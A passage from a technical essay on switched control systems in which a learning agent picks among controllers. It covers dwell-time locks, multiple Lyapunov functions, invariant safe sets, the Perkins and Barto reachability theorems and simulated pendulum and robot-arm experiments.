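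With a dwell time of 3.5 seconds the rail is still stable, but W may be twice W₀ when the soft controller is switched back on. The guaranteed speed at the mark drops to 0.35 metres per second, and the guarantee no longer covers the example. A designer who needs only convergence can use the shorter dwell time, but one who must also avoid a wall has to either wait longer or permit a smaller set of starts.

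### Multiple Lyapunov functions

Branicky introduced *multiple Lyapunov functions*, one per mode, in a 1993 report, *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, and a 1998 journal paper, *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. One way to use them is to require a minimum dwell time. The more general way is to compare the functions' values at the switches, whatever the time between them.

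In the simplest version, which Lin and Antsaklis state for linear modes, each function falls while its mode is active, and switching to another mode's function never raises the value. A weaker condition applies to each mode separately and uses the value of Vᵢ each time the agent switches mode i on. If, for every mode, this value falls by enough from one activation to the next, relative to the size of the state, the system is asymptotically stable, even if the value of the active mode's function jumps up at some switches.

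The growing swing fails this test. If the mass first leaves the mark at one metre per second, the soft function equals 1, 2.53 and 6.40 at successive times the soft controller switches on. The reverse rule, with stiff on the way out and soft on the way back, passes even the simplest version of the test. Both functions equal v² at the mark, so the value doesn't change at that switch, and at the turning point it drops from 4x² to x². This rule switches after as little as 0.76 seconds, far sooner than any dwell time we have calculated would allow.

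Each function has to fall only in the region where the agent uses its mode, so the method also covers modes that are not stable alone. Lin and Antsaklis give this pair:

- mode 1: dx/dt = 10y, dy/dt = 0;
- mode 2: dx/dt = 1.5x + 2y, dy/dt = −2x − 0.5y.

Mode 1 never reduces y, and in mode 2 the state spirals outward. The switching rule uses mode 1 where x/y lies between −4 and 2, and mode 2 elsewhere. From (−4, 1), mode 1 takes the state to (2, 1) in 0.6 seconds. Mode 2 then takes it to (3.47, −0.87) in 0.33 seconds, and the rule switches back to mode 1. This point is the starting point with both signs flipped and 13% closer to the origin, so the state converges. No dwell-time argument could prove this, because the state would not converge if the system stayed in either mode.

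These conditions concern the values along actual trajectories, so an engineer would have to check them again whenever learning changes the agent's policy. By contrast, a dwell time is easy to impose on any policy.

### Putting a lock on a learner

The usual way to impose a dwell time is a lock. After each switch, the system ignores requests for a different controller until a timer runs out. The proof then covers a random or badly trained agent, because the only property of the policy it relies on is the gaps between switches. Some algorithms that minimise regret among unproven controllers include a dwell-time filter for a similar purpose.

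A lock gives the same guarantee as the hold intervals discussed earlier, with less delay. With a seven-second hold interval, an agent that decides to stay with its controller commits to another seven seconds. Under a lock, it can switch at any moment once the timer has run out.

The lock still delays the agent's reactions. Suppose the agent has just switched to the soft controller when something knocks the mass through the mark towards the wall at 0.7 metres per second. The stiff controller would stop the mass at −0.32. With the soft one, the mass hits the wall 0.9 seconds later, about six seconds before the lock opens and the agent can switch back.

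The lock also prevents good switching. The reverse rule described above reduces the speed at the mark to 6% of its initial value in three half-swings, or 7.3 seconds, while either controller alone leaves about half of the swing after that time. An agent with a seven-second lock cannot use the reverse rule, however well it has learned.

A lock also relies on every controller in the library being stable. If one of them has c = −0.2 by mistake and the agent picks it, the swing doubles before the agent can choose again.

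An average dwell time is less restrictive than a minimum dwell time. The system can allow the agent N₀ switches and restore one every τₐ seconds, up to that maximum. An agent that hasn't switched recently can then react to a disturbance at once. I think this is useful when disturbances are rare, but the designer must first check that the worst burst of switches can't drive the system into the wall.

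With either device, the agent must observe more than x and v. Suppose it selects the stiff controller while the soft one is active. If the timer has run out, the stiff controller takes over. If five seconds remain, the soft one continues, and the mass ends up somewhere else. An agent that observes only x and v cannot distinguish these cases, so it learns an average of their costs, which is wrong for both. The decision problem is no longer Markov, because the next state depends on when the last switch happened. Adding the active controller and the remaining time to the agent's state makes the problem Markov again. With a budget, the state must include the number of switches left and the time until the next one is added.

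The designer can instead consult the agent only when the lock is open and treat each locked period as one long step, as in the options model. The timer then always reads zero when the agent decides, though the agent must still know which controller is on. In either case, the designer needs to choose the discount factor γ with some care. With γ = 0.9 per tenth of a second, costs after a seven-second lock count for less than a thousandth of their value, so the agent would barely consider the state the system is in when the lock ends. With γ = 0.99, they count for about half.

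### When the controllers are still learning

So far the controllers have been fixed. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Feedback Control of Switched Systems* (2020), Greene, Abudia and colleagues study a learner that improves the controller within each mode while the plant is running. An outside signal, rather than the learner, picks the mode. Each mode has its own dynamics and cost. For each mode, a "critic" estimates the *value function*, the lowest total cost still to come from a given state, and an "actor" uses a similar estimate to compute the control input.

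The Lyapunov function for a mode is its true value function plus terms for the squared errors of the actor and critic. A switch can therefore increase the Lyapunov function more than on the rail, because the new mode may have worse estimates as well as a higher true value. A mode learns only while it is active, so a mode that the signal first selects late in the run still has its initial estimates.

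Greene and colleagues prove that, with a long enough dwell time, the state and the estimation errors enter a neighbourhood of zero and stay there. They do not prove convergence to zero, since the networks can only approximate the value functions. The dwell time they print is

τ* = ln(μ^N)/(ζ₀ − ζ*) = N ln μ/(ζ₀ − ζ*),

where N is the total number of switches, ζ₀ is the guaranteed decay rate within the modes, and ζ* is the slower rate the designer will accept overall. Read literally, a plan with a hundred switches needs holds a hundred times as long as a plan with one. The inequality behind the formula actually limits the total time for all N switches, so the usual argument would divide by N and require only ln μ/(ζ₀ − ζ*) per hold.

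The proof also assumes that each value function lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance from the target. This is true for linear plants with quadratic costs, but Greene and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for nonlinear plants. They report no simulation and do not claim that the switched trajectory as a whole is optimal.

A follow-up by Makumi, Greene and colleagues, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning-based Supervisory Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, also lets the agent control the switching. Several controllers learn at once, even while inactive, for a plant whose dynamics are partly unknown, and the agent picks the one with the lowest estimated future cost. The required dwell time now depends on the state at the switch, and near the target any positive time is enough. This removes the need for the quadratic bounds.

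The two theorems in this follow-up concern stability, and neither shows that switching lowers the cost. The selection rule is also questionable, because each controller minimises a different cost function. Halving every weight in one cost function halves the cost estimates for its controller without changing which controller is best for that function, so the agent could come to prefer that controller for no good reason. Makumi and colleagues offer their proofs on request instead of printing them, and their paper, too, includes no simulation.

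### When a switch changes what the controller tracks

A robot arm often has more quantities worth controlling, such as joint angles and gripper positions, than it has motors. In *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)*, Mizzoni, van Goor and colleagues (2025) let the controller track one selection of these quantities, or outputs, at a time. The controller is *feedback-linearising*, meaning it cancels the nonlinear terms in the plant's equations so that the errors in the selected outputs follow linear equations. Each selection describes the arm in different coordinates, so a switch changes how the controller measures the error.

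They derive the dwell time

τ = (1/α) ln(LCp(ε + N)/ε).

Here α is the slowest decay rate, C allows for an initial rise in the error, L limits how much a change of coordinates can magnify the error, and p is the number of motors. The designer chooses the tolerance ε. N measures how inconsistent the planned paths for different outputs are, and does not count switches here. If the paths are fully consistent, N is zero and the formula reduces to ln(LCp)/α, which is ln μ/λ with μ = LCp and λ = α.

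If the paths differ, waiting longer between switches lets the controller bring each error down to ε + N, but not reliably below N. The rail has the same problem if the soft controller steers to x = 0 and the stiff one to x = 0.1. However long the agent waits, the mass is about ten centimetres from its new target just after each switch.

Mizzoni and colleagues also prove that if the planned paths keep a large enough margin from the edge of the safe set, the state remains in that set after an initial settling period. The necessary margin grows with N, and no dwell time can remove the part that depends on N. The theorem does not cover the settling period, when the errors may be largest.

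An outside signal chooses the outputs, and nothing in the system learns. Mizzoni and colleagues simulated a planar three-joint arm with two vacuum grippers and five selections of outputs. When two consecutive selections shared an output, that output kept converging through the switch, as the theory predicts. The paper gives no values of L, C or N for the arm, so the simulation illustrates the method but doesn't test whether the dwell time is accurate.

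### Adaptation and delay use up the margin

An agent may tune a controller while also choosing when to replace it. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves what this costs. If the parameters of the active controller change, so does its Lyapunov function, and this can offset part of the decay. Let γ be the decay rate with fixed parameters, ρ the fastest rate of adaptation, and L the sensitivity of the function to it. With ν as the largest jump at a switch, the average dwell time must exceed

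ln ν / (γ − Lρ).

A delay of d seconds in sensing or computing has a similar effect, with βd in place of Lρ, where β measures the sensitivity to delay. When adaptation and delay are both present, the paper subtracts both terms from γ. On the rail, adaptation that reduced the decay rate from 0.2 to 0.1 would double the dwell time from 7 to 14 seconds. If adaptation reduced the rate to zero, no dwell time would be long enough for the proof.

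Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, had already combined upper limits on the delays with a lower limit on the average dwell time for linear modes. The 2026 paper adds adaptation and changes to the control architecture, and counts all these effects against a single margin.

Its simulations use a linear system with two state variables and constants estimated from the modes' matrices: γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2, L = 0.8 and β = 2.5. Without adaptation or delay, the formula gives a dwell time of 1.30 seconds. With ρ = 0.15 and a delay of 0.03 seconds, it gives 1.9 seconds. With the same ρ and delay, the simulated system was stable when the dwell time was 4 seconds.

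These runs are weak evidence for the formula. The paper puts the simulated boundary without delay at about 1.2 seconds in the text but about 1.35 in a caption. If 1.35 is right, some systems above 1.30 seconds are unstable, even though 1.30 is supposed to be sufficient for stability. The estimate of γ also omits a term in the simulated equation that acts on the delayed state. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the slowest decay rate of the second mode is only 0.10.

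The unstable run combined much faster adaptation, a longer delay and a dwell time of 0.4 seconds. That dwell time is well below the simulated boundary even without the other two changes, so fast switching alone might explain the divergence. The paper nevertheless calls a negative margin a reliable early sign of instability. The theorem does not support this, because it guarantees stability when the margin is positive and implies nothing when it is negative.

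## What it takes for every switching policy to be safe

People who call a switching agent safe may mean that each of its controllers is safe when used alone, that the policy it has learned is safe, or that every policy it could follow is safe. Only the last claim covers an agent that is still learning, and whether it holds depends on the library of controllers rather than on the agent.

### Three claims about safety

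Suppose the designer allows only some of the plant's states, such as those within one metre of the mark on the rail. Written out in full, the claims are:

- Each controller is safe alone: for every controller i there is a set Sᵢ of allowed states that the system never leaves while i stays on.
- The learned policy is safe: there is a set S of allowed states such that, from every state in S, the controller that the policy picks can lead only to states in S.
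- Every policy is safe: there is a set S of allowed states such that, for every state s in S, every controller in the library and every possible next state s′, s′ is in S.

A choice may have several possible next states, because disturbances also act on the plant. A library that meets the last condition is *safe for any choice*, as long as the system starts in S. For a plant without random disturbances, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, state the condition in one line:

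F(s, a) ∈ S for every s in S and every a in A,

where A is the library and F gives the next state.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in S, and if the current state is in S, the next one is too, whichever controller the agent picks. The system therefore never leaves S.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose no policy can take the system from a given starting state to a forbidden one. Let R contain that state and every state that some sequence of choices can reach from it. Every state in R is allowed, and every choice from a state in R leads to a state in R, so R is a set of the required kind.

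The claim about single controllers is too weak to guarantee safety under switching, because it allows each controller its own invariant set. Let c = 0.2 on the rail. The disc x² + v² ≤ 1 is invariant under the soft controller, and the ellipse 4x² + v² ≤ 4 is invariant under the stiff one. Both sets lie within the one-metre limit, and the ellipse contains the disc, so either controller alone would keep the mass within the limit forever from any state in the disc. But suppose the mass leaves the mark at 0.9 metres per second, and the agent uses the soft controller on the way out and the stiff one on the way back. The mass then returns to the mark at 1.43 metres per second, which is outside the disc. If the agent now switches back to the soft controller, the mass crosses the limit on the other side 3.2 seconds after the start.

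A safe learned policy does not make the library safe either. With the same damping, the reverse rule (stiff on the way out, soft on the way back) makes the swing shrink, but further training could change that rule.

A random agent is a better test in principle. If it gives every controller some chance at every decision, it can produce any finite sequence of choices. So if the random agent is safe with probability one on a plant without disturbances, every policy is safe on that plant. In simulation, though, a particular sequence of 20 choices between two controllers comes up only about once in a million runs.

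Papers use the term "invariant set" in different senses. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) requires the state to remain in the set under every mode. *Discrete-time MPC for switched systems with applications to biomedical problems* (2020) requires only that some mode keeps it there, and notes that the field has no agreed definition. The disc at c = 0.2 meets the weaker requirement because the agent can always choose the soft controller. That is enough for a designer who trusts the selector, but it does not protect against a bad choice.

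Tan, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, show how a computer can check a claim about every switching policy. They write the switched system as a program with a loop that, on each pass, picks any mode and follows it for any length of time. To prove that all runs are safe, one needs a *loop invariant*, which is a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by each pass of the loop, and implies safety. Their proofs run in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems that can also search for suitable Lyapunov functions.

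### A safe set for the rail

Let c = 2 and keep the limit |x| ≤ 1. As shown earlier, the function

V = 4x² + 2xv + v² = 3x² + (x + v)²

falls in both modes, so each of its sublevel sets is invariant under both controllers. The remaining task is to find the largest one that fits inside the limit. Since 3x² never exceeds V, every state with V ≤ 3 has |x| ≤ 1. The safe set is therefore the ellipse

4x² + 2xv + v² ≤ 3.

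The ellipse touches the limit at x = 1, v = −1 and at x = −1, v = 1, so an ellipse with a larger value of V would cross it. The ellipse includes starts from rest up to 0.87 metres from the mark and speeds of up to 1.73 metres per second at the mark. From any state in the ellipse, the mass stays within the limit whatever the agent chooses.

Tsai and colleagues give a formula for plants with more state variables. If V = zᵀPz and each variable z_ℓ may be at most m_ℓ in size, the largest sublevel set that fits is V ≤ ρ, where

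ρ = the smallest of m_ℓ² / (P⁻¹)_ℓℓ over all ℓ.

On the rail, the diagonal entries of P⁻¹ are 1/3 for position and 4/3 for velocity, so the position limit gives ρ = 3. If the designer also limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, that limit gives ρ = 1.69, and the safe set shrinks to V ≤ 1.69.

The largest safe set is bigger than the ellipse. While the mass moves away from the mark, the soft controller brakes least, so it is the worst choice. If the mass leaves the mark at 2.72 metres per second, the soft controller stops it exactly at the limit, and any other choice stops it sooner. The largest safe set therefore allows speeds at the mark more than 50% higher than the ellipse does.

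For linear modes in discrete time, one can compute the largest safe set by starting with all allowed states and repeatedly removing those from which some choice of mode leads out of the remaining set. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* reports that, under mild conditions, such a set exists if the joint spectral radius is below one. With M modes, the number of subproblems at round k can grow in proportion to M^(k+1), which is 78,125 for five modes and k = 6.

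Finding any common set can be the hard part. Tsai and colleagues built two libraries of controllers. The controllers in the first share a common quadratic Lyapunov function. Those in the second have more widely spaced gains, and although each is stable alone, the same search found no such function for them. Tsai and colleagues point out that some other type of certificate might still exist.

### Room for disturbances

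Suppose an unknown force d, never larger than D newtons, acts on the mass along with the motor. It adds 2(x + v)d to the rate of change of V. Without the disturbance, that rate is at most −(x² + v²) in both modes. Let r² = x² + v². Since |x + v| is at most √2 r,

dV/dt ≤ −r² + 2√2 D r,

which is zero or negative when r² ≥ 8D². On the edge of the set V ≤ ρ, r² is at least ρ/4.30, where 4.30 is the largest eigenvalue of P. The disturbance therefore cannot push the state across the edge if ρ is at least 34.4D². Together with the position limit, this gives

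34.4D² ≤ ρ ≤ 3.

The upper limit keeps the set inside the allowed states. The lower limit is needed because the controllers push back only weakly near the target, so a small force can carry the state out of a very small set. For example, a steady push of 0.1 newtons moves the soft controller's resting position to x = 0.1, where V = 0.04, so the set V ≤ 0.03 is no longer invariant. With D = 0.1, the calculation certifies every ρ from 0.34 to 3.

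If D is more than 0.295 newtons, the lower limit exceeds the upper one and the calculation certifies no set. The library may still be safe, because the bounds on r are rough. It can't be safe if D exceeds one newton, since a steady push of that size would take the soft controller's resting position past the limit.

The disturbance also prevents the mass from converging to the mark. V is certain to fall only while it is above 34.4D². With D = 0.1, this guarantees only that the mass gets to within about 0.34 metres of the mark.

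Tsai and colleagues derive the two limits in general form for a quadcopter that follows a planned path. They treat the fourth derivative of the path, which the feedback controllers do not cancel, as the disturbance. The lower limit on ρ grows with the square of that derivative, so a designer who finds no suitable ρ can plan a smoother path instead of rebuilding the library.

### Guaranteed arrival

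An invariant set keeps the mass away from the limit but doesn't necessarily bring it to the goal. Perkins and Barto prove two theorems about reaching a goal. Both treat the agent as a black box and use a target set T and a function L that is positive outside T.

The first theorem requires a fixed amount Δ > 0 such that, from every state s outside T and under every available choice, every possible next state s′ either lies in T or satisfies

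L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ.

The system then enters T within k = ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps. If it took k steps without entering T, L would fall by at least kΔ ≥ L(s), to zero or below. This is impossible because L is positive everywhere outside T.

The theorem can give very different time limits for the same library, depending on L. On the rail with c = 2 and half-second holds, let T be the set V ≤ 0.001875, which lies inside the goal region of five centimetres and five centimetres per second. V falls by at least 12.5% per hold, but near T that is only about 0.000235. With L = V and a start at V = 3, the limit is 12,761 steps, or about an hour and three quarters. With L = ln(V/0.001875), L starts at 7.38 and falls by at least 0.134 per hold, so the limit is 56 steps, or 28 seconds. The logarithm gives a tighter limit because V shrinks by at least a constant factor per hold, so its logarithm falls by at least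 a constant amount.

### When descent is only likely

The second theorem covers cases where noise can raise L even when the agent chooses well, or where some controllers in the library do not always lower L. It requires L to have an upper bound U outside T. At every step outside T, regardless of what happened before, the agent must also have probability at least q of picking a controller that, with probability at least p, either takes the system into T or lowers L by Δ. Under these conditions, the system enters T with probability one, and the probability that it has not arrived after k steps shrinks exponentially in k.

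For the proof, let n be U/Δ rounded up. A run of n successful steps takes the system into T from anywhere, and the chance of such a run is at least (pq)ⁿ. The chance that a block of n steps fails to bring the system to T is therefore at most 1 − (pq)ⁿ, and the chance that m blocks in a row all fail is at most

(1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ,

which goes to zero as m grows.

This bound can be extremely weak. With n = 10 and pq = 0.05, the chance of ten successes in a row is about one in ten trillion, so at one second per step, the bound on the average arrival time is about three million years. The proof assumes that a single failed step can undo all progress. If no choice raises L, the successes need not be consecutive, and the average arrival time is at most 10/0.05 = 200 steps.

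The upper bound on L is essential. Suppose L has no upper bound, and at each step it rises by one with probability 0.9 and falls by one with probability 0.1. Starting from L = 1, the system reaches zero with probability only 1/9, even though it can descend at every step. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a global upper bound is unusual in work on random systems. They suggest studying other conditions, such as the *supermartingale* property, which requires that the expected value of L never rises. The example violates this property because L rises by 0.8 per step on average.

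The probability p comes from the plant and q comes from the agent. If every controller in the library has a chance p of lowering L, then q = 1 and the theorem holds for any choice. If only some controllers do, the guarantee depends on how the agent behaves.

One of Perkins and Barto's pendulum agents, for example, can choose between two certified controllers, which always add energy, and two constant torques, one in each direction. While learning, it picks at random a tenth of the time, so it keeps choosing certified controllers and is sure to reach the goal eventually. (Perkins and Barto set q = 0.1, but only half of the random picks are certified controllers, so these picks guarantee only q = 0.05. Any positive q is enough for the theorem.) Without exploration, the agent may choose the same constant torque forever, which keeps the pendulum on a closed path that never reaches the goal. The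 guarantee therefore no longer holds when the designer turns exploration off, although many would expect this to make the agent safer.

### Which theorem gives which property

Perkins and Barto list five properties, and the theorems differ in which of them they establish. Several entries in the table depend on whether T is *closed*, meaning that no choice leads out of it.

| Property | L falls by Δ under every choice | L has a chance of falling by Δ |
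|---|---|---|
| Remain in T | only if T is closed | only if T is closed |
| Reach T | yes, within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up | with probability one, no fixed time limit |
| Reach T and remain | yes, if T is closed | with probability one, if T is closed |
| Return to T infinitely often | yes | with probability one |
| Converge to T | yes, if T is closed | with probability one, if T is closed |

Infinite return needs no extra condition because the theorem applies again each time the system leaves T. The first theorem also ensures that L does not exceed its starting value at any decision until the system reaches T. Perkins and Barto treat this as a safety property because it limits how far the system can stray. The second theorem gives no such limit below U.

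Designers can make T closed by taking the choice of controller away from the agent once the system reaches T. For the pendulum, L is two minus the mechanical energy, and T is the set of states with exactly the energy of the upright rest position. Once the pendulum has that energy, it swings towards upright with zero torque and stays there. Taking the choice away also prevents the agent from adding more energy than the equipment can withstand.

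With random disturbances, some of these properties become almost useless as guarantees. Perkins and Barto also study a pendulum whose angle receives random kicks of unlimited size. No controller can keep it upright forever, but the kicks bring it near upright infinitely often with probability one, even if the motor does nothing. Every agent therefore satisfies the reaching and returning properties, and the designer needs a measure of how much of the time the pendulum stays up.

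### Turning any controller into a descending one

Perkins and Barto also show how to build a library that satisfies the first theorem. They start with a *reference controller* that is known to lower L from every state outside T. They then modify any other controller C so that it acts as C wherever C lowers L fast enough and as the reference controller everywhere else.

They apply this to a simulated three-joint arm that must reach a fully extended horizontal position. The reference controller moves the arm there directly, and its design supplies L. The modified version of C uses the reference controller whenever L is below 0.1 or C would lower L at a rate of less than 0.1 per second. Two of the original controllers move the arm more quickly or more gently. Two others fold it into positions away from the goal. Neither of these would ever complete the task alone, but a folded arm is easier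 to swing round the first joint. With the recipe, the agent can fold the arm as long as this also lowers L. Every one-second choice then either takes the arm into the goal region or lowers L by at least a fixed Δ.

On the rail, the recipe makes it safe to add constant pushes of +4 and −4 newtons to the library. With c = 2, a push u changes V at the rate

dV/dt = (8x + 2v)v + 2(x + v)u.

In this example, the stiff controller is the reference, and a constant push is allowed only while it lowers V by at least 0.1 per second. From rest at x = 1, the agent chooses the modified −4 push. After 0.34 seconds, the mass is at x = 0.77 and moving at 1.35 metres per second. The push would no longer lower V fast enough, so the stiff controller takes over. The agent waits another 0.54 seconds, then chooses the modified +4 push, which brings the mass almost to rest at the mark in 0.23 seconds.

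The trip takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with just under one second for a direct agent and 2.3 seconds for the best schedule of the soft and stiff controllers with half-second steps. Part of the improvement over that schedule comes from letting the agent switch at any moment. All four controllers lower V, so the safe ellipse is still valid for the larger library.

The recipe requires knowing L and calculating how fast C would change it, which takes a model of the plant. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule that needs neither. The rule uses a learned policy, its *critic* (here, an estimate of the reward still to come) and a fallback controller that reaches the goal from every state. The system records the critic's best estimate so far. If the current estimate exceeds the record by at least a fixed amount ν, the learned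 policy acts and the system updates the record. Otherwise the fallback acts, apart from a small chance that the learned policy acts anyway.

The proof shows that the learned policy gets only finitely many turns, with probability one. If the critic's estimates can't exceed zero, the first is −300 and ν = 1, the record can rise at most 300 times. The probabilities of a random turn must have a finite sum over all time, and the Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that only finitely many random turns occur, with probability one. After some point the fallback acts alone and takes the system to the goal. Perkins and Barto's first theorem uses a similar counting argument, but here each improvement uses up one of the learned policy's turns without necessarily bringing the system closer to the goal.

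The critic can be very inaccurate as long as its estimates have an upper limit. A trained network's output may not have one, so Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, cap it. They state that the method does not detect or prevent constraint violations. On the rail, the learned policy could hit a wall during one of its turns, long before the fallback takes over permanently.

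### What the guarantee covers

In their review, Kushwaha and Biron credit Lyapunov functions with making any switching policy safe, but this is true only if every controller in the library decreases the same function. Perkins and Barto warn that giving the agent some controllers designed with Lyapunov analysis does not by itself ensure good behaviour.

When the condition holds, the guarantee applies however the controller is chosen, even if an agent explores at random, learns from a reward with the wrong sign, or runs on a corrupted network, or if an intruder takes over the selector. On the rail with c = 2 and no disturbance, an intruder who knows the exact state and can switch at any moment can't move the mass out of the ellipse or stop V from shrinking at the guaranteed rate. The intruder can only slow the trip and waste energy.

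This protection applies only while one of the certified controllers is running. If a software fault cuts off the motor command as the mass passes the mark at 1.5 metres per second, the mass coasts past the limit two thirds of a second later. The code that runs the controllers and switches between them must therefore be reliable, even if the agent is not.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the plant. On the rail, the ellipse remains invariant if the true damping is between about 1.54 and 8.46, so a designer who aimed for 2 has some room for error. Below 1.54, V rises in some states under the soft controller and this proof fails. Perkins and Barto conjecture that their approach would also work for a class of plants if one function decreases for all of them, as V does for this range of damping.

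A delay breaks the proof in a different way, because the controller then responds to an old state. If the delay is longer than about 0.36 seconds, the stiff controller is unstable even on its own, so any switching rule that may stay with it is unsafe. Tsai and colleagues exclude delay, model mismatch and motor saturation from their theorem and examine such conditions only in simulation.

Saturation is easier to include, because the designer can calculate the largest force the controllers will command. Inside the rail ellipse, the soft controller commands at most 3.61 newtons and the stiff one at most 4, which is the motor's limit. A motor that could supply only 2 newtons would require the smaller set V ≤ 0.75.

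The guarantee covers only the hazards that the designer has written into the safe set. Tsai and colleagues define safety as keeping the quadcopter's tracking errors within specified limits, and say that their certificate does not guarantee that other physical constraints are met. For example, a quadcopter that follows its path perfectly can still hit a tree on that path.

Finally, a condition on the next state may not keep the system safe between decisions. With c = 0.2, suppose the agent always picks the soft controller and decides every 3.16 seconds, which is one half-swing. If the mass leaves the mark at 1.3 metres per second, it is back at the mark at every decision, moving more slowly each time. Between the first two decisions, however, it travels out to 1.12 metres and breaks the limit. A proof that covers only the decision times would miss this. Perkins and Barto's certified controllers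 for the pendulum and the deterministic arm avoid the problem because they lower L continuously, as both controllers do with V on the rail when c = 2. The whole trajectory then stays in the sublevel set, however long the agent holds each choice.

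## Experiments with agents restricted to certified controllers

A library of controllers that is safe for any choice may still be poor for learning, because the certificate can rule out the controllers that would finish the task fastest. Experiments are needed to measure how much the restriction reduces performance and how much trouble it prevents. Perkins and Barto ran ten experiments for their 2002 paper, all in simulation, comparing restricted agents with freer ones.

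### Four agents and a pendulum

In their units, gravity exerts a torque of one on the pendulum when it is horizontal. The motor can supply at most 0.225, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The energy is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest and two when it stands upright. The task is to bring it almost exactly upright and at rest as quickly as possible.

Two certified controllers always raise the pendulum's energy by pushing in the direction of motion, one with full torque and the other with half. Each halves its push near positions where that push would exactly balance gravity, because the pendulum could otherwise linger there.

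Four agents had different controllers to choose from:

- The *restricted* agent had only the two certified controllers.
- The *mixed* agent had the certified controllers and two constant torques, full power in either direction.
- The *constant-torque* agent had only the constant torques.
- The *unguided* agent had the constant torques and a balancing controller that works only near upright.

For all but the unguided agent, the system turned the motor off once the pendulum had enough energy to reach the upright position, and the pendulum then coasted up to the goal.

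Perkins and Barto trained each agent in 25 runs of 20,000 trials. Each choice lasted one second, and the agent chose at random a tenth of the time. Every learning trial was followed by a test trial with learning and exploration turned off. A trial ended after 900 seconds if the agent had not reached the goal.

| | Restricted | Mixed | Constant-torque | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten tests that reached the goal | 100% | 96% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
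| Average time, first ten tests (s) | 25.4 | 70.7 | 222 | 584 |
| Average time, last 1,000 tests (s) | 21.0 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Longest learning trial (s) | 34.6 | 80.9 | 171 | timeout |
| Longest test (s) | 35.2 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The restricted agent's first tests took about as long as the full-torque certified controller takes by itself (24.8 seconds), and the worst of its 500,000 tests took 35.2 seconds. The unguided agent failed half of its early tests but ended up the fastest.

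The mixed agent had both of the restricted agent's controllers but was free to ignore them. In ten of its first 250 tests, the pendulum never reached the goal. If the reported average counts each of these as 900 seconds, the other tests averaged about 36 seconds, the same as the agent's early learning trials. No learning trial took longer than 80.9 seconds, because random choices kept bringing the certified controllers back into use.

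These failures became rare with training. The final average is 19.8 seconds, with a margin of error of 0.1, and one timeout per run in the last 1,000 tests would have raised it by about 0.9 seconds. But an engineer watching the agent would not know, after any given failure, whether another would follow.

### Why the restricted agent ends slower

At the end of training, the restricted agent took 21.0 seconds, 12% longer than the unguided agent's 18.7. Part of the difference arises because the unguided agent can keep pushing the pendulum towards upright at the end of the swing and then brake, while the others have to let it coast. The constant-torque agent also had to coast and took 19.5 seconds, so most of the difference comes from the rule that the energy must always rise.

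The motor adds energy at a rate equal to torque times speed, so pushing against the motion near the top of a swing, where the pendulum is slow, loses little energy and saves time. Suppose the pendulum is 30 degrees from hanging and still moving outward at 0.1 radians per second. Gravity slows it at 0.5 radians per second squared. The full-torque certified controller pushes with the motion, which reduces the deceleration to 0.275. The pendulum then takes 0.36 seconds to stop and another 0.14 seconds to regain its speed on the way back.

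An agent that briefly pushes against the motion turns the pendulum round in 0.28 seconds instead of 0.50. It gives up about 0.006 units of energy by doing so, but the motor adds 0.025 units in the time saved near the bottom of the same swing, where the speed is about 0.5.

The restricted agent can get some of this benefit by using the half-torque controller until the pendulum stops. The turn then takes 0.40 seconds. Switching between two certified controllers can therefore beat using the stronger one alone, even though the stronger one adds energy faster at almost every moment.

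### A robot arm

The arm experiments compared two agents, each with the reference controller and four others. The designers had modified the first agent's four so that they always lower the Lyapunov function, as described in the previous section. The second agent had the unmodified originals. The designers gave it sensible controllers too, rather than constant torques, because constant torques had almost never brought the arm to its goal in pilot tests.

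The cost of a trial adds up the squared distance of the joints from the goal position and the squared torque beyond what is needed to hold the arm there. The reference controller alone averages 434. The restricted agent averaged 445 in its early tests and 320 in its last ones. The freer agent averaged 2,219 in its early tests, with a margin of error of 1,900, and 284 in its last ones, so the restriction raised the final cost by 13%.

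The restricted agent's highest cost in a single test was 2,412, while the freer agent's was 244,510, about a hundred times as high. No test of the restricted agent lasted longer than 10.9 seconds, but some of the freer agent's tests reached the limit of 250 time steps. An agent never finishes if it keeps choosing one of the controllers that fold the arm.

### The price depends on exploration

The final tests overstate how much performance an agent loses by being restricted to certified controllers if it keeps learning while in use, because exploration was turned off in those tests. The next table compares final performance with and without exploration. It includes the versions with random disturbances, where the pendulum's score is the number of seconds out of 999 that it is not near upright. Lower is better throughout. The freer agent in the first row is the unguided one.

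| Task | Restricted, no exploration | Freer, no exploration | Restricted, exploring | Freer, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (s) | 21.0 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Pendulum with disturbances (s) | 193 | 203 | 279 | 301 |
| Arm (cost) | 320 | 284 | 353 | 442 |
| Arm with disturbances (cost) | 327 | 308 | 360 | 474 |

With exploration on, the restricted agent did better in every row, except that the mixed pendulum agent averaged 21.0 seconds, slightly less than the restricted agent. Random choices raised the cost of the arm task by 10% for the restricted agent and by 56% for the freer one, because a random certified controller still makes progress.

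With disturbances, the restriction did not measurably hurt the pendulum agent's performance, even without exploration. The difference between 193 and 203 seconds is borderline statistically significant. The restriction applied only when the pendulum was more than about 30 degrees from upright. Closer to upright, the agent could apply full torque in either direction or none, which was all it needed for balancing.

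### Eighty-one settings for a quadcopter

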